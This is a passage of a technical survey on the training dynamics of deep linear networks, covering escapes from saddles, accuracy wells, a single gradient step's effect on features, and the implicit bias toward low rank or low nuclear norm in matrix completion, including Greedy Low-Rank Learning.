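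Their main theorem keeps the width fixed and multiplies random weights by a factor α that goes to zero. It covers any twice-differentiable convex loss on the product matrix if the gradient at zero has a single largest singular value. The network leaves the saddle at zero along the path of a network with one unit per layer, apart from a rotation of the hidden units, so the product matrix is close to rank one. The escape time is of order ln(1/α) for two layers and α^(−(N−2)) for N > 2 layers, as in the balanced formulas.

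To prove this, they approximated the loss near zero by its lowest-order terms and showed that its fastest escape paths all have rank one. They then showed that the real training path escapes at almost the maximum speed, so it must follow one of these paths.

The theorem is proven to hold with probability 1 for networks with two or three layers, and with probability at least one half for deeper ones. The difficulty is ruling out training that gets stuck at zero or at a saddle connected to it. This can happen in a three-layer network with one unit per layer. If the weights have equal size and a negative product, and s is positive, gradient flow shrinks them towards zero and they never escape. Random initial weights almost never have exactly equal sizes, but Jacot and colleagues could rule out all such traps only for networks with up to three layers. They conjectured that the probability is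 1 at every depth.

### What remains unproved after the first step

They also conjectured that the same thing happens at each later saddle. Training would approach a rank-one saddle, leave it along a path of rank two, and continue in this way until it reached a minimum. A four-layer network trained to complete a 10-by-10 rank-three matrix did show three plateaus.

The proof for the first escape does not extend to the next saddle. Random initialisation guarantees a generic direction at the first saddle, but the network might approach the next one along an exceptional direction that prevents a quick escape. The curvature also differs between the two saddles in networks with more than two layers. The loss has no curvature at zero, but at the rank-one saddle it curves upwards in the directions that would disturb the mode already learned, so the network must escape along the remaining flat directions.

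A little noise near each saddle could solve the problem of direction, as Jacot and colleagues noted, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) takes up noisy gradients. For gradient flow, other results, some of them older than the conjecture, cover parts of it:

- For two layers, Martin and colleagues proved the sequence for whitened inputs and their particular random start.
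- For three or more layers, Li and colleagues characterised the limiting path from a vanishing multiple of the identity, which is a balanced start.
- *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) establishes time intervals in which the product matrix has an effective rank close to that of a low-rank approximation of the target.
- *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) follows a broader class of networks after they leave zero. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), this amounts to a description of the first saddle they meet, while the full sequence in deeper networks remains an open problem.

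*The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, 2026) points out that the known convergence theorems for three or more layers do not rule out training from a random start ending at a matrix whose rank is too low.

The escape times are less specific to linear networks than the rest of the theory. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved them for networks with a single output and smooth activation functions such as tanh. The escape time depends on the number of layers that start small, not the total number. If two layers start at scale ε and the others at scale one, it grows like ln(1/ε), even in a network with ten layers. If r ≥ 3 layers start at scale ε, it grows like ε^(−(r−2)).

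Rawal and DeWeese also found that such a network leaves the first saddle only once. When the target contains several nonlinear features, they all begin to grow together, in proportions that the data and the target fix in advance. This is obvious in a linear network, because a single output allows only one mode.

### Correct answers before the loss moves

Suppose a network has one output per class and assigns each input to the class with the largest output. Dividing all outputs by a million does not change these assignments, so accuracy can rise and fall while the outputs are still too small to affect the loss.

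Gusev and colleagues found that it does both. During the first plateau accuracy climbs quickly, then collapses, and it recovers only when the loss begins to fall. They call this an accuracy well. For a two-layer network with whitened inputs and tiny random weights, the product matrix during the plateau is on average proportional to

Σᵢ sinh(2sᵢt) pᵢqᵢᵀ

Early in training, sinh(2st) is close to 2st, so the modes have the same relative strengths as in the target. For two modes with target strengths 3 and 1, the ratio between them at time 0.05 is 3.04. If the network is wide enough to average out the randomness of its initial weights, it already classifies as the full target would. Later, sinh grows exponentially, and by time 2 the ratio is about 3,000. The network now classifies almost entirely by its strongest mode, which might separate animals from plants but not a canary from a salmon. The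 weaker modes become visible again only after the strongest has stopped growing.

In an extreme example, the network learns a random rule that assigns one of p output symbols to each of p input symbols. If k inputs share an output, the mode for that output has strength √k. Gusev and colleagues proved that the accuracy of a two-layer network rises to 100 per cent, falls to zero and returns to 100 per cent, in the limit where the initial weights vanish first and the task and the network then grow together. Accuracy recovers only if the network has more than about 0.63p hidden units, since roughly that many different outputs occur. If the rule is a permutation, all modes have the same strength and accuracy never falls.

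Plain regression has no such well if the target itself classifies every example correctly. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, linear networks with two and three layers showed the well, but a single-layer network did not. For three or more layers and a unique strongest mode, the proof of the collapse relies on the first-escape theorem of Jacot and colleagues, so beyond three layers the collapse is guaranteed only with the same probability of at least one half. The recovery is proved only for aligned, balanced weights, where the growth equation applies. Depth also produces wells that the theory does not explain, such as one that a three-layer network showed even on a permutation.

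These results change what the first plateau means. The product matrix contains information about all the modes almost from the beginning, but unequal growth then hides the weaker ones. The modes become large one after another, and the loss falls accordingly, but this is not the order in which the network first picks them up.

### What one gradient step can do

Training can change the hidden layers even earlier, and can do so even when the initial weights are not small. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) calculated how a single gradient step affects each layer's feature kernel in a very wide network with one output. The kernel is a table of the similarity between the layer's responses to each pair of training inputs. They used the mean-field scaling, which corresponds to the borderline γ = 1.

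Before the step, every layer has the same kernel K as the raw inputs. If y lists the n training targets and η is the step size, the kernel of layer ℓ after the step is

K + (η²/n²)(1² + 2² + … + ℓ²) KyyᵀK

The added matrix has rank one and reflects the relation between inputs and targets. It is 14 times as large in the third layer as in the first, and 385 times as large in the tenth. Deeper layers therefore learn the task faster, but because the network has only one output, there is no sequence of modes to observe.

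Bhandarkar and Hanin then tested whether the new features improve prediction on unseen data. They applied ridge regression to them, which penalises large coefficients and so shrinks the predictions. The new features give the same predictions as the original ones, multiplied by a constant of at least 1. This reverses some of the shrinkage but also amplifies noise.

If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best-tuned ridge regression on the original features is at least as good. The first step helps when the inputs vary much more along one direction and the target depends on that direction. With a fifth as many examples as input dimensions and 11 times the usual variance along the special direction, it is guaranteed to help for signal-to-noise ratios between about 0.13 and 0.48. Whitening the inputs makes the theory of the steps tractable, but it also removes the unequal variance that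 makes this first step useful.

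## Matrix completion: does training minimise a norm or the rank?

In matrix completion, the data include only some of the target matrix's entries. Many matrices can therefore fit the data perfectly, and learning in steps may affect which one training finds. The standard example is a table of film ratings, with a row for each user, a column for each film and most cells empty.

### What an explanation has to do

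A d-by-d matrix of rank r has r(2d − r) degrees of freedom, which *Compressive Sensing* (2026) uses to judge how many measurements are needed to recover it. A 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 has only 975, so a fraction of its 10,000 entries can be enough to determine it. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits the observed entries is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) describes the usual substitute, minimising the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which is a convex problem. Under some technical conditions, the solution is very likely to be the true matrix once the number of observed entries is close to the minimum needed for recovery.

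A two-layer linear network with d hidden units can represent every d-by-d matrix, so it puts no limit on the rank. Yet gradient descent from small weights usually fills in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix well. If we ran gradient descent on the matrix entries directly, starting from zero, the missing ones would stay at zero because the loss doesn't depend on them.

Arora and colleagues ask for a description of which solutions training prefers that makes no use of the held-out entries, because saying that it prefers solutions that generalise would only restate this observation. Plain linear regression has such a description. Every gradient step is a linear combination of the training inputs, so training from zero can reach only one perfect fit, the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Many researchers hoped that training a factorisation would minimise some other norm.

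The training method may also hardly matter, because most weights that fit the data may predict the rest correctly. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) considers replacing gradient descent with guessing, where random weights are drawn repeatedly until some fit the data. It proves that as a factorisation becomes wider, the guessed solutions become no better than random weights drawn without using the data. As a linear factorisation becomes deeper, with Gaussian weights scaled to keep the product at norm one, the guessed solutions become perfect. A wide two-layer network therefore needs gradient descent to predict well, but depth favours low rank even without it.

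### The nuclear norm conjecture

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) proposed that training minimises the nuclear norm. They wrote the matrix as W = UUᵀ with a square U, so W is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Each measurement is a weighted sum of W's entries, with the weights in a symmetric matrix Aᵢ. Observing a single entry is a special case.

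Gradient flow starts with W equal to α times any full-rank matrix and runs for infinite time. If the final matrices converge, as α goes to zero, to a matrix that fits the data, they conjecture that this limit has the smallest nuclear norm of all fits without negative eigenvalues.

One experiment used 300 random measurements of a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 2. When U started at a norm of 0.0001, gradient descent recovered the matrix well, and the nuclear norm of its solution was almost the minimum. Another experiment covered a grid of small completion problems, with four of the six distinct entries of a symmetric 3-by-3 matrix observed and ten possible values for each. When U started small, most solutions had nearly minimal nuclear norm, and the remaining deviations could have been numerical error. The pattern was weaker when U started at a norm of 1.

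The match was looser on MovieLens, a set of about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users:

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Least nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on two factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the entries | 20,912 | 1.000 |

The factorisation's nuclear norm was within 6 per cent of the minimum, but the factorisation predicted the held-out ratings better than the minimum-norm matrix. Gunasekar and colleagues also saw gaps in nuclear norm in some simulated problems. They considered whether the initialisation was not small enough, the numerical methods were inaccurate, or the conjecture needed weakening.

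### Why commuting measurements are easier

Let R be the sum of the measurement matrices Aᵢ, each multiplied by the current error in its measurement. Up to a constant factor in time, gradient flow gives

dW/dt = −RW − WR

When the data include the whole target, this reduces to the equation that Min and Vidal solved. In general, R keeps changing direction. Gunasekar and colleagues could solve the equation when the measurement matrices commute, meaning that AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair. All the Aᵢ then have the same eigenvectors, and W keeps them too if it starts at α times the identity. Its k-th eigenvalue is

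wₖ = α exp(2 Σᵢ cᵢaᵢₖ)

where aᵢₖ is the k-th eigenvalue of Aᵢ, and cᵢ is minus the error in measurement i, accumulated over time.

Suppose the only measurement of a matrix with eigenvalues w₁ and w₂ is 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The eigenvalues grow as αe^(4c) and αe^(2c), so when w₁ reaches 1, w₂ is √α. For small α, training therefore ends near (1, 0), which has nuclear norm 1. The fit (0, 2) also has rank one, but its nuclear norm is 2.

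The general proof rescales the accumulated errors to νᵢ = 2cᵢ/ln(1/α), which turns the formula into

wₖ = α^(1 − Σᵢ νᵢaᵢₖ)

As α goes to zero, the exponent must approach zero for any eigenvalue with a positive limit, and it can't stay negative for any eigenvalue, because that eigenvalue would diverge. In the limit, the matrix Σᵢ νᵢAᵢ therefore has eigenvalue 1 wherever W's eigenvalue is positive and at most 1 elsewhere. Any matrix V that fits the measurements yᵢ and has no negative eigenvalues has a nuclear norm equal to its trace, which is at least Σᵢ νᵢyᵢ. W's trace equals this bound, so no such V has a smaller nuclear norm than W.

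When the measurements don't commute, the order in which training corrects the errors matters. Alternating small corrections can move W in directions that no single measurement provides. Even with only two measurements, some sequence of errors can move W almost anywhere. Gunasekar and colleagues expected the errors in actual training to change too smoothly for this to matter when the initialisation is small, but they had no proof.

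In matrix completion, the measurement matrices for two observed entries commute only if the entries lie in different rows and different columns. Two ratings of the same film violate this condition, so the proof excludes almost every completion problem of practical interest.

### Few entries, deeper networks

With enough observed entries, the matrix of least nuclear norm is also the true low-rank matrix, so an experiment can't show whether training favours a low norm or a low rank. Arora and colleagues therefore varied the number of observed entries. They completed random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, using factorisations of two, three and four layers with 100 hidden units per layer. The learning rate and the standard deviation of the starting weights were both 0.001.

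They measured effective rank, which changes continuously and so can reflect small singular values. It is calculated by dividing each singular value by the sum of them all, taking the entropy of the resulting proportions, and raising e to that power. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and values of 99 and 1 give 1.06.

With many observed entries, factorisations of every depth recovered the true matrix, as did nuclear norm minimisation. With fewer, the factorisations ended at matrices with a larger nuclear norm, a lower effective rank and a smaller reconstruction error than nuclear norm minimisation gave. The effect was stronger with three or four layers than with two. Smaller starting weights lowered the two-layer network's effective rank further but made no visible difference to the deeper ones, which fits the finding that depth reduces the need for very small starting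 weights. The gaps that Gunasekar and colleagues had seen also appeared when there were few measurements.

Arora and colleagues extended the proof for the commuting case to every depth and showed that deep factorisations initialised at a multiple of the identity also end at a solution of least nuclear norm, under the same assumptions about the limit. This rules out a natural explanation for why depth might strengthen the preference for low rank, namely that deeper networks minimise the sum of σᵖ over the singular values σ, for some p below 1. The sum is the p-th power of a Schatten quasi-norm, and it approaches the rank as p approaches zero.

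In one of their examples, training ends at a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1, 1, 0, …, 0. Changing entries (1, 2) and (2, 1) from 0 to ε, with 0 < ε ≤ 1, still fits the data and makes the first two singular values 1 + ε and 1 − ε. The nuclear norm stays at 2, but the sum of the pth powers of the singular values falls for every p between 0 and 1, so training has not reached even a local minimum of that sum. At ε = 1 the matrix has rank one, while the trained matrix has rank two, so training has not minimised the rank either.

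The extension also weakens the original case for the nuclear norm. The commuting proof was the main theoretical support for the conjecture, but the same argument supports the nuclear norm equally at all depths, even though depth clearly changes the result in experiments. Arora and colleagues concluded that the commuting case was a poor guide to other cases, and conjectured that no single norm or quasi-norm could describe the preference. They analysed the path of training instead and derived the growth equation for the singular values.

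### A problem in which every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, gave a proof that uses only a two-by-two matrix. The first row is a missing entry x and a 1, and the second row is 1 and 0. Every value of x fits the data, and the determinant is always −1, so every fit has rank two. The product of the singular values is 1, and their difference is |x|. At x = 0 the singular values are both 1, and at x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, with an effective rank of 1.06. A larger |x| brings the matrix closer to rank one but also increases the nuclear norm, which is √(x² + 4). In this problem, minimising any norm or quasi-norm keeps x within a bounded range, while approaching rank one requires |x| to go to infinity.

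Razin and Cohen assume gradient flow and balanced starting weights, with at least two layers. By the growth equation, no singular value of the product matrix can reach zero in finite time, so its determinant never changes sign. Suppose it starts positive. Then throughout training

w₁₁w₂₂ > w₁₂w₂₁

Fitting the data pushes the right-hand side towards 1 and w₂₂ towards zero, so w₁₁ grows without bound. If the loss is 0.00005, for example, every observed entry is within 0.01 of its target, and |w₁₁| is above 98. As the loss goes to zero, every norm and quasi-norm goes to infinity, while the effective rank goes to 1.

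The determinant is positive with probability one half under the usual random initialisations, and scaling down the initial weights doesn't change its sign. Smaller initial weights therefore can't restore a bias towards small norms.

The result still holds when the missing entry x need not go to infinity, for example if the observed 0 is replaced by 0.01. The smallest nuclear norm is then 2, at x = 0.01, and the only rank-one fit has x = 100. If training starts with a positive determinant, any perfect fit it reaches must have x of at least 100, so its nuclear norm is at least fifty times the minimum.

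Several limits apply to the theorem:

- It does not cover the half of random starts that have a negative determinant.
- It describes what happens if the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen proved that it does only for two layers started from a multiple of the identity, though it also approached zero in their experiments with deeper networks.
- In the original example the solution has no finite limit, so the example does not strictly contradict the 2017 conjecture, which assumes one. Li and colleagues refuted that conjecture with a four-by-four example.
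- A preference for rank over norms in this problem does not prove that training finds the lowest rank in others.

In his thesis, Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, still calls rank minimisation only a "potentially more useful interpretation".

Unbounded growth is also a problem for many other theories, which assume that the weights stay bounded. Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025), in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, report that the preference for approximately low rank persists in experiments where the factors keep growing, because the growing factors align with a few directions.

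### Which entries the data connect

The two accounts also disagreed because they were based on different patterns of observed entries. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (Bai, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) represents a pattern as a graph, with a dot for each row and each column that has at least one observed entry. A line joins row i to column j if entry (i, j) is observed. The pattern is connected if every dot can be reached from every other dot along the lines.

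They trained two-layer factorisations from small random weights on three patterns, each with one more entry than the last:

| Observed entries, row by row | Graph | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, ?), (3, ?, ?), (?, ?, 5) | Two pieces, one with a gap | Neither the least nuclear norm nor the lowest rank |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (?, ?, 5) | Two pieces, both without gaps | Least nuclear norm, but not lowest rank |
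| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (6, ?, 5) | Connected | Lowest rank, but not least nuclear norm |

Across all possible patterns of observed entries in a 3-by-3 matrix, training reached the lowest possible rank exactly when the pattern was connected. The three observed entries in Razin and Cohen's problem are connected. Commuting entries have no row or column in common, so two or more of them are always disconnected.

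Connectivity matters because the equations of motion split into two independent systems if the graph of observed entries has two separate pieces. In a two-layer network, each row and each column of the matrix has its own weight vector in the space of hidden units, and entry (i, j) is the dot product of the vectors for row i and column j. These two vectors affect each other directly only if the data include that entry.

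Bai and colleagues trained on the matrix with rows (1, ?, 3), (?, 5, ?) and (3, ?, 9). Its known entries form two groups that share no row or column. The four corners are one mode of strength 10, and the centre is another of strength 5. Training learned the corners first and the centre second, and each group grew along its own random direction in hidden space. If θ is the angle between these directions, the missing entry next to the 1 ends at about √5 cos θ, which depends on the random seed. The nuclear norm is 15, the smallest possible value, for every θ. The matrix would also have rank one at θ = 0, but nothing in training turns the two directions towards each other, so the result has rank two.

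When the observed entries formed a connected pattern, training from very small weights reduced the loss in steps. One example was a 4-by-4 matrix with one missing entry, where filling in 1.2 reduces the rank to three. At each plateau in the loss, the product matrix was close to the best approximation of the corresponding rank, and training ended near rank three. Larger starting weights almost always led to rank four.

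Bai and colleagues proved only part of what they observed in experiments. For patterns whose pieces have no gaps, they proved that training ends at the solution with the least nuclear norm, if the limit exists and fits the data. This generalises the commuting case, in which every piece is a single entry. For connected patterns, they proved that training reaches the lowest rank, but they had to assume that it finds the best fit at each rank along the way. They left open why connected patterns would satisfy that assumption.

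### How a third layer connects the entries

With three or more layers, every observed entry depends on all the weights in the middle matrices, so entries can affect one another even if they share no row or column. *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* (2022) found that depth-three networks tended strongly towards rank-one solutions in 20-by-20 problems where only the diagonal was observed, which is a completely disconnected pattern.

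*Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion* (Shin and Yun, 2026) solves a family of such problems. The smallest is a 2 × 2 matrix whose diagonal entries are both 1 and whose other two entries are missing. Every layer starts with α on the diagonal and α/10 elsewhere. By symmetry, (1, 1) and (1, −1) then remain eigenvectors of the product matrix throughout training, with eigenvalues σ₁ and σ₂. A perfect fit requires σ₁ + σ₂ = 2, and the missing entries are (σ₁ − σ₂)/2.

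Both modes face the same error, so only the power of σ in the growth equation separates them. With two layers, σ₁ and σ₂ grow at the same relative rate and keep their initial ratio of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.49. They end at 1.20 and 0.80, however small α is. With three layers, the larger mode grows faster relative to its size, and the quantity that stays constant is

σ₂^(−1/3) − σ₁^(−1/3) ≈ 0.2/α

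The modes end at about 1.96 and 0.04 for α = 0.1, and at 1.9999 and 0.0001 for α = 0.01. As α shrinks, the missing entries approach 1 and the matrix approaches rank one.

All these results have a nuclear norm of 2, so the nuclear norm does not distinguish between them. If every layer starts at a multiple of the identity, σ₁ and σ₂ start equal and never separate, whatever the depth. Arora and colleagues used this initialisation in their commuting theorem, which explains how the effect of depth could be absent from that theorem.

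Shin and Yun proved that the learned matrix approaches rank one for three or more layers when the observed entries form equal square blocks along the diagonal and all have the same positive value. Their theorem requires the special starting weights above, where the ratio of diagonal to off-diagonal weights can be any fixed number greater than 1. It does not cover random starting weights, but experiments showed the same trend with random starts and with noisy or unequal observations.

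They also found that the preference for low rank can disappear if the data arrive in two batches. For example, a two-layer network starts from a multiple of the identity, fits the two diagonal 1s, and ends at the identity matrix. The second batch adds a 1 in the upper right corner, which makes the pattern of observed entries connected, and a rank-one solution now requires a 1 in the lower left. But the weights are no longer small, so the loss falls exponentially without a plateau, as in lazy training, and the lower left entry becomes negative.

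## Greedy Low-Rank Learning: the path that training follows

Neither the nuclear norm nor the rank predicts where training ends in every matrix-completion problem. Li and colleagues instead described the path of training with an algorithm, Greedy Low-Rank Learning, which raises the rank of a matrix one step at a time. Under some assumptions, gradient flow from a vanishing initialisation follows the path this algorithm takes.

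### The algorithm

The model is again W = UUᵀ with a square U, so W has no negative eigenvalues. The loss can be any smooth convex function of W. A product of two different factors also fits this framework if the factors are stacked into one tall matrix, as before.

Write D for the negative gradient of the loss with respect to W. In matrix completion, D is a table of the remaining errors. It contains the target minus the current value at each observed entry, and 0 at each missing one. Up to a constant factor in time, gradient flow gives

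dU/dt = DU

Every column of U therefore moves according to the same matrix D, and a column of zeros stays zero. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with W = 0 and no columns in U.
2. Compute D at the current W. If D has no positive eigenvalue, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the eigenvector u of D with the largest eigenvalue, scale it to length one, and append √ε·u to U as a new column, where ε is tiny.
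4. Run gradient descent on all the columns of U until the gradient vanishes, then return to step 2.

After r rounds, U has r columns, so W has rank at most r. The new column in step 3 changes W by εuuᵀ, which lowers the loss by about ε times the largest eigenvalue of D. No other column of the same length lowers it as much. The stopping rule in step 2 works because the loss is convex in W. If the existing columns have stopped changing and no tiny new column lowers the loss, no matrix without negative eigenvalues has a lower loss.

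Suppose a matrix has first row (1, 2) and second row (2, ?), where ? is a missing entry. At W = 0, D has rows (1, 2) and (2, 0). Its eigenvalues are about 2.56 and −1.56, and its top eigenvector is about (0.79, 0.62). Gradient descent lengthens and turns the new column until it reaches (1, 2). W then has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), which match every observed entry, so the algorithm stops at rank one with a 4 in the missing entry.

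### Leaving a saddle as power iteration

Ordinary training never adds a column. All d columns of U are there from the start, usually pointing in random directions. But while W is tiny, D stays close to its value at W = 0, and the equation for U is linear:

U(t) ≈ e^(Dt)U(0)

The component of each column along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ grows as e^(μt). This is a continuous version of power iteration, which finds the top eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Soon all the columns lie almost along one line, and W is close to a multiple of uuᵀ. Step 3 of the algorithm creates this state directly.

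Li and colleagues first proved a general version for any smooth system of differential equations near an equilibrium. They assume that small displacements from the equilibrium grow faster in one direction than in any other. In the limit as the starting point approaches the equilibrium, almost every trajectory follows one of two paths, which leave in opposite directions. The starting point affects how long the escape takes, but not what the two paths are. For W, only one of them is possible, because the other would give W a negative eigenvalue.

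Jacot and colleagues describe a similar greedy algorithm for deep linear networks. They argue that, because the algorithm involves no randomness, their conjecture about later saddles implies that training should also become deterministic as the random initialisation shrinks to zero, apart from rotations of the hidden units. This should hold even in networks of finite width.

### The rank-one theorem

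Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the two largest eigenvalues of D at W = 0. The theorem for the first phase assumes that μ₁ is positive and strictly larger than μ₂. It also needs a start with some weight on uuᵀ, which α times any full-rank matrix without negative eigenvalues has. If we count time from the escape, which comes after roughly ln(1/α)/(2μ₁), then at any fixed time the distance between W and the algorithm's limiting path is at most a constant times

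α^((μ₁ − μ₂)/(3μ₁ − μ₂))

The exponent comes from balancing two errors in the proof. Suppose we follow the linear equation until W reaches size a, and the full equation afterwards. The linear equation ignores terms whose size relative to W is about a, which favours a small a. But a larger a gives power iteration more time to suppress the other directions. The remainder that fades most slowly relative to the main part combines the first two eigenvectors. It grows at rate μ₁ + μ₂, compared with 2μ₁ for the main part, so its relative size is (α/a)^((μ₁ − μ₂)/(2μ₁)) when W reaches size a. Setting the two errors equal gives the a that appears in the bound.

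For eigenvalues 3 and 1, the exponent is 1/4, so an initialisation 10,000 times smaller reduces the bound tenfold. In the main experiments of Li and colleagues, the eigenvalues were 6.23 and 5.41. The exponent is only 0.06, so reducing the bound tenfold requires an initialisation about 10¹⁶ times smaller.

Most of this error comes from power iteration. A start at εuuᵀ is already aligned, and its distance from the limiting path is only proportional to ε. Li and colleagues compared aligned and random starts with norms from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵, and the aligned starts came orders of magnitude closer to a reference point on the path. Running the algorithm therefore finds the limiting path with much less computation than training from an extremely small random start.

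A second theorem covers the end of training. If the rank-one path stays bounded and ends at a minimum of the loss over all matrices without negative eigenvalues, then gradient flow ends at the same minimum in the limit of small α. The theorem also assumes that the loss is analytic, as the squared error is.

If a higher rank could reduce the error left at the end of the rank-one path, gradient flow comes close to that endpoint but eventually leaves it, however small α is. This happens because, with a square U, every point of zero gradient is either a global minimum or a saddle with a direction of negative curvature, and random starts have probability zero of ending at such a saddle. Once gradient flow leaves, the rank-one theorem no longer describes it.

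### Later phases and the missing step

Suppose training is near the algorithm's stopping point at rank r. Small changes to the r columns already learned do not grow, because the stopping point is a local minimum among matrices of rank r or less. Only changes in directions perpendicular to those columns can grow, and they grow fastest along the top eigenvector of D. D now contains the errors left at this saddle, so power iteration starts again with a new matrix.

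Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow then leaves along the algorithm's next path if the difference between W and the saddle has a large enough part along the new direction. As α goes to zero, this part must remain at least a fixed fraction of the whole difference. The choice of starting point guarantees this at W = 0. At later saddles it depends on the earlier phases, and Li and colleagues did not prove that the condition holds there.

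The assumption is plausible. W has no negative eigenvalues, so the part along the new direction cannot be negative. While training stays near the saddle, errors in the existing columns normally shrink and the new part grows, so its share should increase. The equivalence for all phases also requires that the top eigenvalue of D be unique at every saddle and that each phase end at a local minimum for its rank. Li and colleagues expect all three conditions to fail only in exceptional problems. For matrix sensing with suitable random measurements, later proofs cover every phase.

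### A rank-one solution with fifty times the norm

The theorems for the first phase are enough to refute the nuclear norm conjecture of 2017. This takes a problem in which training ends at rank one, while a matrix of higher rank fits the data with a smaller nuclear norm. Li and colleagues found one with a symmetric four-by-four matrix in which only the entries 1, 100 and 100 and their mirror images are known:

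| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Rank | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | ?, ?, 1, 100 | ?, ?, 100, ? | 1, 100, ?, ? | 100, ?, ?, ? | | |
| Least nuclear norm | 100, 1, 1, 100 | 1, 100, 100, 1 | 1, 100, 100, 1 | 100, 1, 1, 100 | 2 | 400 |
| Limit of training | 1, 100, 1, 100 | 100, 10,000, 100, 10,000 | 1, 100, 1, 100 | 100, 10,000, 100, 10,000 | 1 | 20,002 |

The nuclear norm of a matrix without negative eigenvalues is the sum of its diagonal entries. If such a matrix has an off-diagonal entry of 100, the two diagonal entries in that entry's row and column must add up to at least 200. Here the entries in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 3 are both 100, so the first and fourth diagonal entries add up to at least 200, and so do the second and third. Every fit therefore has a nuclear norm of at least 400.

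At W = 0, the two largest eigenvalues of D are about 100.5 and 99.5, so the rank-one theorem applies. The top eigenvector has the form (x, y, x, y), and the symmetry of the problem preserves this form throughout the first phase. Only two equations remain:

dx/dt = x(1 − x²) + y(100 − xy),  dy/dt = x(100 − xy)

Their only stationary points are (0, 0), (1, 100) and (−1, −100). The last two give the same W, which fits the data exactly. The loss falls along the path, so the path cannot return to (0, 0), and Li and colleagues proved that it stays bounded. It must therefore converge to the rank-one fit.

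The numbers x and y start almost equal. Then x rises to about 7 and falls back to 1, while y climbs to 100. When the nuclear norm rises past 400, the matrix still has an entry of around 40 where the data have a 1. At rank one, correcting this entry requires a smaller x and a larger y, which increases the nuclear norm fiftyfold.

Unlike in Razin and Cohen's two-by-two problem, the final matrices here converge to a fit as α goes to zero, as the conjecture requires. This fit does not have the smallest nuclear norm, so the conjecture is false.

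The example is much less informative about training from an ordinary small start, because the eigenvalues 100.5 and 99.5 are so close. If U starts at 10⁻¹⁰ times the identity, then when its part along the first eigenvector reaches size one, its part along the second has already reached about 0.8. The matrix of least nuclear norm is a combination of almost exactly these two directions, so such a run should end near that matrix. But the construction also works with 100 replaced by any R > 1. With R = 2, the nuclear norms are 8 and 10 and the eigenvalues are 2.56 and 1.56, so training can follow the rank-one path from far larger starts.

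### Tests on partly observed matrices

Li and colleagues tested the equivalence beyond the first phase experimentally. Their target was a random symmetric 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3, with eigenvalues 17.41, 8.85 and 4.31. Each pair of mirror-image entries had a 30 per cent chance of being observed. The algorithm went through three phases and ended at the target.

They then ran gradient descent on a two-layer factorisation from random starts of several sizes, with 20 random seeds for each size. At every step they measured the distance from W to the nearest point on the algorithm's path. With smaller starts, the training paths stayed closer to the algorithm's path and passed close to the same saddles. This supports the unproved alignment assumption, at least for random problems like these.

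Another experiment reduced the share of observed entries to 25 per cent and compared the algorithm with three other methods, including an older greedy method called Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, this method also takes the top eigenvector u of D in each round and adds uuᵀ to a collection, but then adjusts only the coefficients of the matrices in the collection, not their directions.

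The two-by-two example shows the drawback of adjusting only the coefficient. The first direction, (0.79, 0.62), differs from the solution's direction, (1, 2), so the best fit has 1.86 and 1.45 where the data have 1 and 2. Adding a second direction removes these errors, but the result has rank two and 4.06 in the missing entry. Greedy Low-Rank Learning needs only one column because it can change the direction of that column.

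Greedy Low-Rank Learning fully recovered the target on the 20-by-20 problem. Gradient descent from a moderately small initialisation did not, but it came closer than Rank-1 Matrix Pursuit or nuclear norm minimisation. Greedy Low-Rank Learning is slow, however, because every phase involves a long run of gradient descent on all the columns.

### More than two layers

In the deep version, each round adds one hidden unit with tiny weights to every hidden layer, again along the top eigenvector of D. Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow follows the first phase of this algorithm if the layers are balanced and the product matrix starts at α times the identity. Their proof also requires that D at W = 0 has no negative eigenvalue with absolute value greater than μ₁, which they regard as a technical restriction.

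As in the earlier two-mode example, depth limits how much the other modes grow during the first escape. The remainder outside the first mode stays of order α with three or more layers, but reaches order α^(1 − μ₂/μ₁) with two. For μ₁ = 6.23, μ₂ = 5.41 and α = 10⁻⁷, the two-layer remainder is about 0.12, ignoring constants, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the deeper factorisation.

The difference can build up over several phases. With two layers, each phase raises the remainder to a power below 1. If the power were always one half, a remainder of 10⁻⁸ would become 10⁻⁴ after one phase and 10⁻² after two. Li and colleagues conjecture that with three or more layers, later phases, like the first, only multiply the remainder by a constant. In their experiments, factorisations with three and four layers came much closer to the algorithm's stopping points than those with two, and an initialisation scale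 of about 10⁻³ was already small enough to produce nearly low-rank solutions. Going beyond three layers made little difference.

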